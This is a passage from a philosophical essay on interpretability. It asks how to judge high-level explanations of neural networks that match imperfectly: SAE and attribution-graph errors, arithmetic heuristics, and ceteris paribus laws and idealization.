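Engels and colleagues then separated the linearly predictable part of the error from the rest. The predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, which suggests that it contains features that larger dictionaries can learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variation unexplained and the other left 59%. The features from the predictable part were also somewhat easier to interpret. The SAE itself may introduce the unpredictable part, or that part may be structure that doesn't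 break down into a few features.

Replacing activations with their reconstruction makes a language model worse at predicting text, and adding back either part of the error repaired the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. The error therefore has a causal effect on performance, but this doesn't show that it carries specific information. Engels and colleagues describe earlier research in which SAE errors did more harm than random changes of the same size. That gap disappeared when other researchers used more realistic changes, based on the difference between two sets of real activations.

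A better test is whether the error from one input pushes the network towards the answer for that input. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, describes such a test on Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with the subject, such as "go" rather than "goes" after "The girls that the assistants hate". Copying certain errors from a sentence that needs the other verb form made the model favour that form. Distortion alone would be unlikely to push the model in that direction. A commenter on the report who had suggested distortion agreed that this result weakened the case for it, though both explanations might be partly right.

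The same project found a real example of an average that conceals failures. A circuit of about 1,000 parts had a mean score of 0.83, but this mean was unreliable because the score divides by a number close to zero whenever the model is unsure. On the 16,433 sentences where the model was confident, the mean was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest, so hardly any individual sentence scored near 0.53. As with Network B, these failures are a reason to look for whatever separates the two groups.

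Studies also measure different things when they report the amount of dark matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), a survey, warns that the published figures are not interchangeable. A small error also doesn't ensure that the dictionary is useful. The SAE in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) left only 3.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 24.2% for a standard statistical method with the same number of components, but the standard method gave better control over the network's behaviour on average. The SAEs that reconstructed activations best also did not reliably give the most control.

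### Error nodes in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach from activations to whole computations. The Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of features to imitate one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model, then substituted the dictionaries for those layers. The resulting "replacement model" should be easier to interpret.

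For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. The average error in imitating a layer was 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Errors in early layers affect later ones, so a modest error per layer can produce a large disagreement in the output.

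To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing amount back at every layer, so that the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. They draw its computation as an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the output. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but have no inputs.

The corrected model has no residual in its output, but it may still use different mechanisms from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change to both models. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. An exact match on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the two models would respond alike to a change.

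The location of the error nodes is more informative, because they can fall on the part of the computation that the explanation needs to cover. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, for a program that searches for passwords. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They think the errors arose because the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the dictionaries on.

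Error nodes don't mark everything that is missing, either. The method takes the model's attention to different words as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its choice of B to a feature that marked B as correct. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through attention, and no error node marked the gap. Residuals can only reveal what the method could have captured, so researchers also need to ask what it leaves out by design.

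### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Sometimes a residual shows that the high-level model describes the wrong kind of process. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that four language models with no special training in arithmetic add numbers in a way quite different from the single procedure one might expect, such as adding digits and carrying.

In Llama 3 8B, they identified a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. They then examined its most important neurons, 200 in each of 16 layers. Most responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds whenever the result is between 150 and 180. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Many of them slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern. No single neuron determines the answer, but their effects add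 up, and the correct answer, 158, usually gets the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers could assign 91% of the neurons to at least one type of pattern. They then disabled one type at a time. On problems that fit the pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The heuristics could therefore be located, they affected the output, and the effect of disabling them was predictable from the input, as we would expect if many partial mechanisms each contributed to the answer. The heuristics also persisted through training. In Pythia 6.9B, those that remained at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier stages. That stability would be surprising if they were noise left by training.

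The evidence against a single algorithm came from looking inside the circuit and selectively disabling its parts. The 4% that the circuit missed contributed almost nothing to this discovery. A circuit can score 96% without anyone knowing what its parts do, and an algorithm that carries digits would also predict nearly all the right answers.

The bag of heuristics also has a residual, because it doesn't fully explain the model's mistakes. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong, although Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that it fails when too few apply. The heuristics' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those problems, as expected, but the difference is too small to explain much about individual errors.

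Ameisen and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Haiku. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the size of the sum, while others determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. This fits separate paths better than a single procedure for the whole sum, since the tens digit is still right and 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers caution against reading too much into such patterns.

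Whether a failure looks like noise therefore depends partly on the high-level model. An answer of 98 that would just be an error if we expected one procedure is informative if we expect one path for the size and another for the last digit. Although the single algorithm fails, we don't have to describe arithmetic neuron by neuron, because "heuristics that respond to the range of the result" is still a high-level description that many neurons can realize.

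### Does a large residual undermine an explanation?

Some researchers think a large residual is damaging whatever its structure. The AI Safety Camp report argues that black-box nodes defeat the purpose of searching for interpretable circuits. If we explain a refusal by pointing to an error node, we still have to explain what happened at that node. Relying on the residual's structure is also a problem, because we can't know the structure of something we don't yet understand. Network A's failures look evenly spread only with respect to the properties researchers have checked. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and a large residual leaves more room for such failures.

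This objection is right about claims of completeness. If a replacement model disagrees with the original on half of the harder prompts, we can't conclude that its features are all that matters. A large residual is also more serious when it comes before the explained part in the computation, as it clearly does with the scrambled request to Haiku, because the explained part may then depend on causes we don't know.

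But many explanations make the narrower claim that a certain component does a certain job, which researchers can test directly. The dictionaries for Haiku have an average error of 21.7%, yet suppressing the features for last digits mostly changed the last digit of the sum, not its size. This is good evidence for the two paths, whatever the error contains. Similarly, astronomers could be confident about the pull of Venus on Mercury while still being wrong about the missing 43 arcseconds.

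Treating size as decisive also makes small residuals look safer than they are. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit came closer to the full network's logit difference than their other circuit did, but it was less complete. Ameisen and colleagues' corrected model matches the original perfectly on a prompt, yet responds differently to changes. A residual's size limits how much of the measured behaviour can be missing in total, but it doesn't show whether the missing part is noise, a side effect of the test or another mechanism. To find out, researchers need to test whether the failures occur on similar inputs, persist under a different intervention and are caused by a specific part of the network. A 10% residual that passes these tests, as Network B's might, is a reason to revise the high-level model. If it fails them after a serious search, noise becomes more likely, though there may still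 be a pattern that nobody has looked for.

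## High-level models as laws with exceptions

Economists use the generalization that the price of a good rises when demand rises and supply stays the same. Sometimes the price doesn't rise, perhaps because a natural disaster disrupts the market or because sellers don't notice the extra demand. Economists therefore add "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus* in Latin) and still use the generalization to explain prices. Philosophers call a generalization that allows exceptions this way a ceteris paribus law.

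A high-level model that matches a network imperfectly may be a law of this kind. Suppose P = X + Y correctly predicts 80% of interchange interventions on an addition network. On this reading, researchers who propose the model claim that, other things being equal, setting P to some value makes the network output that value plus Z. The failures then don't refute the model, just as a flood doesn't refute the economists' law. But the hedge has to rule out something in particular, because a hedge that excuses every failure would protect any model from refutation.

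### Two kinds of hedge

"Other things being equal" can mean that other factors stay constant or that nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) calls these the comparative and exclusive senses. A comparative law might relate the alcohol in a driver's blood to the risk of an accident across cases that don't differ in any other independent factor. Researchers can test such laws without knowing what the other factors are, because randomly assigning people to groups balances them, apart from chance differences.

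The law that planets move in ellipses needs an exclusive hedge, meaning that it holds only when other significant forces are absent. Holding those forces constant is not enough, because a strong, constant pull from a second star would still keep the orbit from being an ellipse.

An interchange intervention already holds other factors constant, since it changes P and leaves the base input unchanged. Holding them constant doesn't help with the network from the previous section that fails on every sum ending in 7. Z stays at 7 throughout the test and the prediction is still wrong, so failures like these need an exclusive hedge.

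Some exclusive hedges are easy to replace with an explicit condition, such as "unless Z is 7". *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith, 2002) regards such hedges as mere laziness. It discusses the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature. The exceptions seem endless, such as someone hammering on the ends of the bar or encasing it in a rigid material, but physicists can cover them all by requiring that there be no external stresses on the bar. Other hedges are harder to make explicit. Nobody could list everything that might stop a bird from flying, and researchers whose model fails on a scattered 20% of tests may likewise be unable to list the conditions under which it fails.

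### "It holds except where it does not"

In 1993, the philosopher Marc Lange described the problem with such hedges as a dilemma. A law with exceptions is false without the hedge, but with it, the law seems to mean only that it holds except where it doesn't, which is true of every generalization. Lange imagines a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile but adds a new exception after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March", until the runner is no longer claiming anything.

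The claim "The output is P + Z unless something interferes" is equally empty if every failure counts as interference. The same qualification would protect P = Y + Z from refutation, even if that model passed only the roughly 7% of tests that a wrong algorithm can pass by coincidence.

Lange's own answer is that scientists in a field share an understanding of what counts as interference, even if they can't write it all down. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, object that a community could quietly change that understanding as new results came in. That danger seems greater in interpretability than in physics, because the field is young and its standards are still changing.

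### Conditions that complete the law

Jerry Fodor had argued since 1974 that sciences such as psychology have laws with exceptions. In 1991 he proposed that lower-level conditions complete these laws. A completer is a condition that guarantees the predicted effect when combined with a particular realizer of the law's starting condition, though neither guarantees it alone. In the simplest version of the proposal, a law with exceptions is true if every such realizer has a completer.

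Stephen Schiffer objected that some realizers of a mental state probably have no completer. The same could happen in a network. Suppose 16 of the 80 realizers of P = 9 never lead to the answer 9 + Z, whatever the rest of the network is doing. If other values of P behave similarly, the model will score about 80%, and the law is false on the simplest version of Fodor's proposal.

Fodor's full proposal allows such realizers as long as they have completers for many other laws about the same state. Mott found a counterexample, which Earman and Roberts discuss. "Other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt" would count as a law, because the realizers of thirst have completers for many genuine laws about thirst. Silverberg's repair also requires sufficiently many realizers to have completers for the law in question, but "sufficiently many" is about as vague as "other things being equal". In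 the network, 64 of the 80 realizers work, and the repair doesn't specify whether that is enough. The remaining 16 can't qualify through completers for other laws either, since the model has only one law about the effects of P.

Relying on completers also makes too many hedged laws true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward showed that on accounts like Fodor's, "other things being equal, charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared" would be true for any value of *n*. The addition model has the same problem. "When P is 9, the output is 12" has a completer (Z is 3), and so does "When P is 9, the output is 15" (Z is 6). Both would be hedged laws, although neither describes what P does in general.

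### An independent explanation for every exception

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey argued in 1995 that anyone who hedges a law with "other things being equal" promises that each exception has an explanation that doesn't depend on the law. The interfering factor must also explain something besides the exception, so that nobody can invent one whenever a prediction fails. Astronomers posited both Neptune and Vulcan to explain anomalies in planetary orbits, but only Neptune met this condition, once they had seen it.

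To keep the promise for a network that scores 80%, researchers would have to explain the 20% of cases that fail. They might find components that recall memorized answers, then show that disabling those components also changes the network's answers on ordinary runs.

Earman and Roberts show that this condition is too easy to meet. Take the supposed law that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and this explanation is independent because the same structure also explains how the ball responds to heat. Every exception can be explained this way, so the supposed law meets the condition even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. The condition would have to require that the shape be relevant, but Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can define relevance here without already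 knowing what a law is.

The condition is even easier to meet for neural networks. Researchers can record every activation, and the activations that produce a failure also produce much of the network's other behaviour. Any failure of any high-level model, including P = Y + Z, therefore has an independent explanation.

Interventions can supply some of the missing relevance. If P = X + Y passes 80% of tests on which rival models make different predictions, P almost certainly affects the output in roughly the way the model describes. Researchers could then combine the score with an independent explanation of each failure. Earman and colleagues think the hedged law would add nothing to a combination like this, because the correlation and the explanations already contain all the evidence and support the same predictions.

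### Doing without hedged laws

Earman and colleagues mainly object that nobody can test hedged laws. A hedged law predicts nothing about a particular case unless other things are equal there. If researchers can check this, they can write the condition into the law and drop the hedge. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a failed prediction counts against the law. Earman and colleagues therefore treat hedged statements as shorthand. An oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, is referring to precise findings about cancer rates and the effects of smoke on cells. Similarly, "other things being equal, the output is P + Z" would be short for the 80% score and whatever researchers know about the failures.

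But scientists can sometimes deal with interference before they know every form it takes. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, argues that physics has methods for handling disturbing factors, so laws don't have to list them. Interpretability has a few such methods. Researchers can repeat a failed test with different replacement values, or restore some of the network's own signals, to find out whether the intervention itself caused the failure.

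Woodward rejects hedged laws too, in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002), but keeps the explanations that seemed to rely on them. Woodward holds that a generalization can explain without being a law if it is invariant, meaning it continues to hold when interventions change the values of its variables. It doesn't have to hold for every value, but there must be at least two values, set by interventions, for which it correctly describes the effect. Beyond that minimum, invariance comes in degrees.

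The important changes are to the variables the generalization mentions. Woodward points out that economists aren't troubled if brain surgery makes a selfish person generous, but they would be if their principles failed whenever prices changed. For the addition model, the equivalent test is to change P, X, Y and Z. Rewording the prompt is more like the surgery, although someone who relies on the network may well care about rewording too.

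This account suits interchange interventions, which test this kind of stability. The model that scores 80% is invariant under most of the interventions tried, and it needs no clause about interference. Lange objects that Woodward's minimum is too weak to separate laws from accidents, and the addition task supports the objection. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), three rival algorithms predict the same output, so a few tests like this would make all three invariant in the minimal sense. A useful claim of invariance therefore has to describe the range over which the generalization holds, such as "X from 1 to 3", which a score of "80% of tests" doesn't do.

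### Hedges that point to a mechanism

Strevens (2012) argues in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* that scientists can give a hedge definite content without knowing what that content is. On this account, a causal generalization is about a particular mechanism, and the hedge restricts the generalization to cases where that mechanism operates successfully, meaning that the conditions it needs are present and nothing interferes with it or undoes its effect. Scientists can pick out the mechanism by pointing to examples of it operating.

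Strevens's main example is Henrietta Leavitt's discovery that the brightness of certain variable stars is related to how long they take to brighten and fade. Leavitt didn't know why the stars varied, but she could still make a claim about whatever made the stars in one small galaxy vary. In several similar cases, astronomers later found that stars that didn't fit a formula varied for a different reason. They treated these stars as a new kind, not as counterexamples.

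A claim of this sort can still be false. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation meant lower unemployment, until both rose together. A mechanism could produce that relationship if people's expectations of inflation stayed constant. But the economists' claim was about the mechanisms that drove the actual economy, so choosing a different mechanism afterwards can't make it true, and Strevens concludes that it was false.

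For the addition network, the claim might be about whatever computes the intermediate sum in layer 7. If the 20% of failures come from other components that recall memorized answers, they are like the stars that vary for another reason and don't count against the claim. If they occur because layer 7 computes the wrong sum, they do count against it. The score would be the same in both cases, so researchers have to trace the failures to find out which is true.

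The account has a problem when there is no single mechanism. Strevens accepts that a claim about "diabetes" was somewhat indeterminate, though still useful, before doctors separated its two types. A claim that "hysteria" causes insomnia had a more serious problem, because the symptoms that Victorian doctors grouped together had many unrelated causes. Researchers who hypothesize about "the addition mechanism" of a language model may be making the same mistake, given the evidence that some models add by combining many separate heuristics.

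Strevens also needs a way to tell when two cases involve the same mechanism, and proposes that they do if they have the same causal explanation. This works for stars because astronomers can agree that small differences in composition don't matter to the explanation. But with a partial match, the dispute is about whether the low-level differences matter.

### Testing a hedge on new inputs

Earman and Roberts describe a sense in which a hedged law could be respectable. It must be approximately true in most of its intended applications, and nobody should be able to produce violations systematically with the vocabulary and techniques of the relevant science. The high-level model of the network that fails on a final 7 doesn't meet the second requirement, because anyone can make the model fail by choosing 7. "Systematically" has to mean more than "repeatedly", since anyone can repeat a failure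 by rerunning the same test. A violation is systematic only if it follows from a general condition that also produces failures on inputs nobody has tried.

The same idea applies when researchers divide inputs among several algorithms according to which interventions succeed. They then claim that each algorithm describes the network "on these inputs", but they chose the inputs because the algorithm succeeded on them. Like the runner's exceptions, this hedge excludes failures by definition. It becomes a real restriction only if researchers can restate it as a property of the inputs, without mentioning success, and use that property to predict which held-out inputs the algorithm will fail on.

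Pîslar and colleagues use the condition "when X is at most 3" to illustrate their definition, not as a finding about GPT-2. This condition could pass. Suppose researchers split the thousand sums at random into two halves. They use each of the 500 sums in the first half as the base in ten tests, with random sources from the same half, and 80% of the 5,000 tests succeed. They then notice that no test failed when X was at most 3 in both the base and the source. About 450 tests meet this condition, and about 90 of those would be expected to fail if X made no difference.

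To check that they haven't just picked a rule to fit the data, the researchers run another 5,000 tests on the other half of the sums. If the roughly 450 tests with small values of X all succeed again, the hedge passes. It identifies in advance a range in which the model is reliable, but it doesn't predict which tests outside that range will fail, since about 78% of those succeed as well.

Now suppose that the failures follow no pattern, and every test has an independent 80% chance of success. About 54 of the first 500 sums will pass all ten of their tests by luck. If the researchers restrict the model to those 54 sums, it has a perfect score on the tests already run. But with new sources, those sums will pass only about 80% of their tests, like all the others, and the list of 54 can't be used to predict results for the second half.

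If a list kept its high score with new sources, that would show that the listed sums have something in common. But the list wouldn't help with any other sum until someone worked out what the listed sums share.

### Exceptions in the model's own terms

The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished two kinds of generalization by what it takes to make them more exact. Scientists can refine a homonomic generalization in its original vocabulary, but they can refine a heteronomic one only by borrowing the vocabulary of another science. Davidson thought only physics has a vocabulary complete enough for exact laws. Psychology doesn't, because physical events such as a stroke can interfere with what people think and do.

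"The output is P + Z unless Z is 7" is a homonomic refinement, since Z is already a variable of the model. "Unless the price is in another currency" is harder to classify. The algorithm for the price task has no currency variable, but researchers could add one and still have a high-level model. Earman and Roberts allow that sciences can adopt each other's terms, so what counts as a hedged law of a science may change as its vocabulary grows.

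The earlier experiment with Gemma shows both kinds of refinement. Position in the list, a variable in the hypothesis, predicted well where the hypothesis held, but features of Gemma's activations predicted it better. Most of the exceptions could therefore be described in the hypothesis's own terms, but the rest required information from the level below.

The ceteris paribus reading achieves a lot when the exceptions are homonomic. Within its stated scope, the model explains why the output became 12 by citing P = 9 and Z = 3, and we can tell from the inputs alone whether the explanation applies. When the exceptions are heteronomic, the model may still explain each success in its own terms, but we have to inspect the activations to tell whether it applies.

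Lange argues that a hedged law can hold where lower-level laws would not. Ecologists have proposed that larger islands support more species, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange thinks this would still be true if birds had organs that weakened the pull of gravity. To find out whether the rule for small values of X is similarly robust, researchers would have to change the network's weights in ways that alter how it computes P. If the rule still held, that would be a reason to think the explanation doesn't depend on how the network computes P.

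This reading fails when the exceptions have no common description in any vocabulary researchers have tried. They can still report that the high-level model is right 80% of the time, but they can't specify the scope within which it explains the network's behavior. They could still say that the output is *normally* P + Z. Gerhard Schurz defends this kind of hedge in the life sciences because evolution keeps living things in their normal states most of the time. Most birds can fly because birds that couldn't would usually have died out. Training selects networks for right answers, but not for how they respond when someone overwrites their activations, so it gives no similar reason to expect the high-level model to be right 80% of the time in new tests.

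## High-level models as idealizations

A ceteris paribus hedge keeps a generalization true by narrowing its scope. An idealization deliberately misdescribes even the cases scientists apply it to, and they keep it because it helps to explain those cases. The ideal gas law, for example, treats the molecules of a gas as if they never interacted. If a high-level model that fails some tests idealizes the network, researchers need to show that the misdescription helps to explain the network, but they don't need a condition that excludes the failures.

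### Leaving out and getting wrong

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, illustrates idealization with the map of the London Underground. Like any map, it abstracts by leaving out detail, but it also idealizes by drawing winding tunnels as straight lines.

In a causal model, omitting details can easily become misrepresentation. The algorithm P = X + Y, O = P + Z harmlessly omits the neurons that hold P. But it also includes no influences on O besides P and Z, which implies that nothing else affects O. If memorized answers sometimes change O, the algorithm is false. An approximate abstraction therefore always gets something wrong, and the error may be a useful idealization or just a mistake.

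In 2012, the philosopher John Norton drew a further distinction, between approximations and idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of the system under study. An idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties give an inexact description of the first. For a stone falling through thin air, "speed = g × time" is an approximation. The corresponding idealization is a stone falling in a vacuum, for which the formula is exactly true. Some approximations have no corresponding idealization. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows, so zero is a good approximation for a huge sphere. But no sphere has a ratio of exactly zero, because every sphere has a finite radius.

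In these terms, the statement "the output is P + Z, give or take 1" might approximate an addition network. An idealization would be another network whose output is exactly P + Z.

In 2007, Michael Weisberg classified idealizations by what scientists do with them. In Galilean idealization, they simplify a problem to make it solvable and plan to remove the distortion when they can. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the factors that matter most and have no such plan. In multiple-models idealization, they use several incompatible models because no single model serves all their aims, as chemists do with two theories of bonding.

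Minimalist idealization gives the clearest support to explanatory autonomy. Researchers who treat a network's failures as noise until better tools arrive are idealizing as Galileo did, and unlike minimalists, they concede that a more detailed explanation would be better. Physicists can add terms to the ideal gas law for interactions between molecules, but where the law works well, each new term contributes almost nothing. Sullivan argues that physicists should keep the simple law even when they have the longer equation, because only the simple law makes clear that the interactions don't matter.

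### Why false models can explain

Philosophers disagree about how a falsehood can help to explain, and their accounts set different tests for a network explanation. The small "and" network from an earlier section shows how far the tests diverge. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it answers True if their sum is greater than 1. The algorithm "V₁ and V₂", which has an IIA of 81.25%, misdescribes the network by treating each neuron as if it responded to only one input.

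On Michael Strevens's account, an idealized model may distort only factors that make no difference to what it explains. To check a factor, we remove it from the full causal story and see whether the rest still entails the outcome. For a network, we remove whatever the high-level model misdescribes and see whether the behaviour survives. Here, we set the two weights of 0.05 to zero. The network still outputs False for the three input pairs that should give False. But when both inputs are True, the total drops from 1.05 to 0.95, and the output changes to False. By this test, the algorithm is an acceptable idealized explanation of the False outputs but not of the True one.

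By this test, we can't excuse a failed intervention if we want to explain the exact output, because something the model omits or distorts has changed that output. We may be able to excuse the failure if we ask a coarser question. If an addition network should output 12 but is sometimes off by 1, whatever shifts the answer makes a difference to whether the output is 12, but not to whether it is between 11 and 13 inclusive.

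Angela Potochnik sets a less strict standard. On this account, an idealized model explains by displaying a causal pattern, a regularity in how some factors depend on others that may have exceptions. The model can distort factors that matter a great deal, as long as they aren't the ones of interest. Potochnik's example is the vampire bat, which shares blood with bats that have failed to feed. Biologists explain the sharing with a game in which two bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and interacts only in pairs. These assumptions are false, but they let biologists isolate how repeated exchange makes sharing beneficial.

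A network explanation passes Potochnik's test if it describes a pattern that interventions confirm and that somebody wants to understand. When both variables in the small network are True, switching either one to False should change the answer to False, and it does in all four tests of this kind. Switching the other variable to True when only one is True should change the answer to True, but the answer doesn't change in any of the four tests. The algorithm is therefore a good guide for someone who wants to stop the network from answering True but not for someone who wants to make it answer True, a difference that the IIA of 81.25% doesn't show.

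Catherine Elgin compares idealized models to samples. A paint chip exemplifies a colour because it has that colour and we use it to refer to the colour, while its size and shape are irrelevant. Similarly, a model of perfectly elastic molecules can exemplify a feature that it shares with real gases. We can test an explanation of a network by naming the feature it exemplifies and checking that the network has it. "V₁ and V₂" passes because it exemplifies the need for both inputs, and the network needs both. A table that lists the four answers also passes, although it describes no intermediate step. An explanation of how the network works must share some feature of its internal organization, such as a separate state for each input, which this network has only roughly.

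Some philosophers object that the falsehoods in an idealized model are merely convenient and that its true parts provide all the understanding. This objection changes little in practice for neural networks, because on every account researchers have to find out what the high-level model gets right.

### The altered network

Norton's definition requires a second system that the high-level model describes exactly. The theorem of Beckers and colleagues mentioned earlier provides one whenever each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. This system is an altered network L′ with the same variables as L but different mechanisms. If the map first rotates the activations, the theorem applies to the rotated coordinates.

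In outline, the construction works like this:

1. For each value of each high-level variable, choose one realizer.
2. Give each group of low-level variables a new mechanism. It translates the states of the earlier groups into high-level values, applies H's rule and produces the realizer chosen for the result.
3. Hold the variables that the map leaves out at constant values.

L′ then behaves exactly as H predicts, because it is H written in the variables of L. The construction doesn't use the mechanisms of the real network or the size of the error, and it doesn't guarantee that any choice of weights could produce L′.

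The theorem therefore makes "H idealizes the network" a weak claim if it means only that H is an exact abstraction of some altered version of the network, because that is true of every algorithm with suitable variables. For example, an algorithm that computes X × Y + Z is an exact abstraction of an altered addition network that outputs 5 instead of 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

The guarantee can fail when high-level variables share low-level ones. Beckers and colleagues give an example that amounts to three switches, A, B and C. One high-level variable records whether A and B differ, and the other records whether B and C differ. The high-level model predicts that the switches always agree, even after someone sets A or B by hand. To make this exactly true, A would have to depend on B and B would have to depend on A, and their causal models don't allow such circles. The model is a poor approximation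 of the switches and, in Norton's sense, has no idealization behind it. (The opposite repair, which corrects H to fit the real network, is also sometimes impossible.)

The claim to idealize becomes informative if L′ has to be close to L. Beckers and colleagues' bound, given earlier, then limits the error of H as an abstraction of the real network:

error ≤ k × α

Here α is the largest low-level distance between L and L′ under any permitted intervention and context, and k is the most by which the map stretches such a distance:

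k = max over i and u of dist( τ(Run(L, u, i)), τ(Run(L′, u, i)) ) / dist( Run(L, u, i), Run(L′, u, i) )

If we change both weights of 0.05 in the small network to zero and the other two weights to 0.6, the altered network passes all 32 interchange interventions for the algorithm "V₁ and V₂", even with activations recorded from the original. Neuron values and totals never differ by more than 0.15 between the two networks, so α is 0.15. The algorithm "V₁ or V₂" also fits some altered network perfectly, but in that network the total for the input (True, False) would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 1, so "and" is much closer than "or" to being true of the original network.

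However, a nearby altered network doesn't ensure that H is accurate. In one failed test, the total is 1.00 in the original network and 1.05 in the altered one, which the map translates into False and True. If we count True as 1 and False as 0, a difference of 0.05 has become a difference of 1, so k is 20 and the bound is 3. Two answers can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 3 guarantees nothing.

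### Errors as misrepresentations

Geiger and colleagues give another reason to prefer a simple, slightly wrong model to a complicated one that fits exactly. They adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The last condition is hard to meet if we accept only high-level models that fit perfectly.

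To adapt an example from Geiger and colleagues, suppose a network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Its only mistake is to treat a 6 and a 9 as the same. A simple algorithm for this task has a variable that means "these two objects are the same". If we use this algorithm to describe the network, we can say that the network misrepresents the 6 and the 9 as the same, which explains its wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm fits perfectly because its variable means "the same, or a 6 and a 9". This variable has the correct value for the pair, so the network isn't misrepresenting anything. Geiger and colleagues infer that we can speak of misrepresentation in intermediate states only if we may sometimes prefer the less accurate abstraction.

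The inference seems right, but it only shows what we gain from the preference, and we could gain the same thing from a bad model. Someone who insists that a network computes Y + Z, when it computes X + Y, could describe each failure as the network misrepresenting Y + Z.

Intervening on the variable doesn't help us choose between the two algorithms either. If we overwrite the state for the 6 and the 9 with one recorded from two obviously different objects, both algorithms predict that the network will now answer correctly. They differ only in the meaning they assign to the original state.

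Testing the network on new inputs is more useful. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a b turned upside down is a q. If the network also treats b and q, d and p, and n and u as the same, its state probably tracks sameness under rotation. The simple algorithm's variable would then be defined incorrectly, and calling the state a misrepresentation would obscure a rule that the network follows consistently. If the network makes an exception only for 6 and 9, it is more reasonable to call that an error. Researchers could also check whether a little more training removes the exception without changing anything else. That result would fit Geiger and colleagues' suggestion that corrections move the network towards the simple algorithm.

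The argument doesn't cover every partial match. GPT-2 small, when trained to add, gets every sum right on ordinary runs, and the high-level algorithms fail to match it only after researchers intervene. With no wrong answers on those ordinary runs, a misrepresentation has little to explain.

### The dispute in explainable AI

Researchers in explainable AI have had a similar dispute. LIME, a well-known method for explaining an opaque model's decisions, makes many small changes to an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

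Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models that are interpretable from the start. According to Sullivan, Rudin holds that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". We can expect some disagreement between an explanation and the opaque model, because if the explanation always gave the same answers, we could use it instead. This reason is weaker for high-level models of a single task. An algorithm that perfectly matched GPT-2's addition could replace GPT-2 for sums, but not for anything else.

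Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the objection in three premises. LIME's simple model computes a different function from the original model, it sometimes gives different answers, and an explanation with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because idealized scientific models have both faults and still provide understanding. He lists three signs that a misdescription is an idealization: it makes the model simple enough to grasp, marks factors that don't matter, and directs attention to a particular causal pattern. LIME, for example, greys out the parts of a picture that made no important difference. These signs are fallible, since a plainly false model can be simple too.

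Fleisher's reply succeeds against the claim that any disagreement disqualifies an explanation. It doesn't show that a particular explanation is a good one, because the greyed-out part of the picture might in fact matter. Sullivan likewise complains that Fleisher considers what these methods aim for and not whether they achieve it, and proposes three rules for checking. In these rules, b is the opaque model and e is the explanation:

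| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x |
| Elimination | b gives the same answer without the features that e treats as irrelevant |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold |

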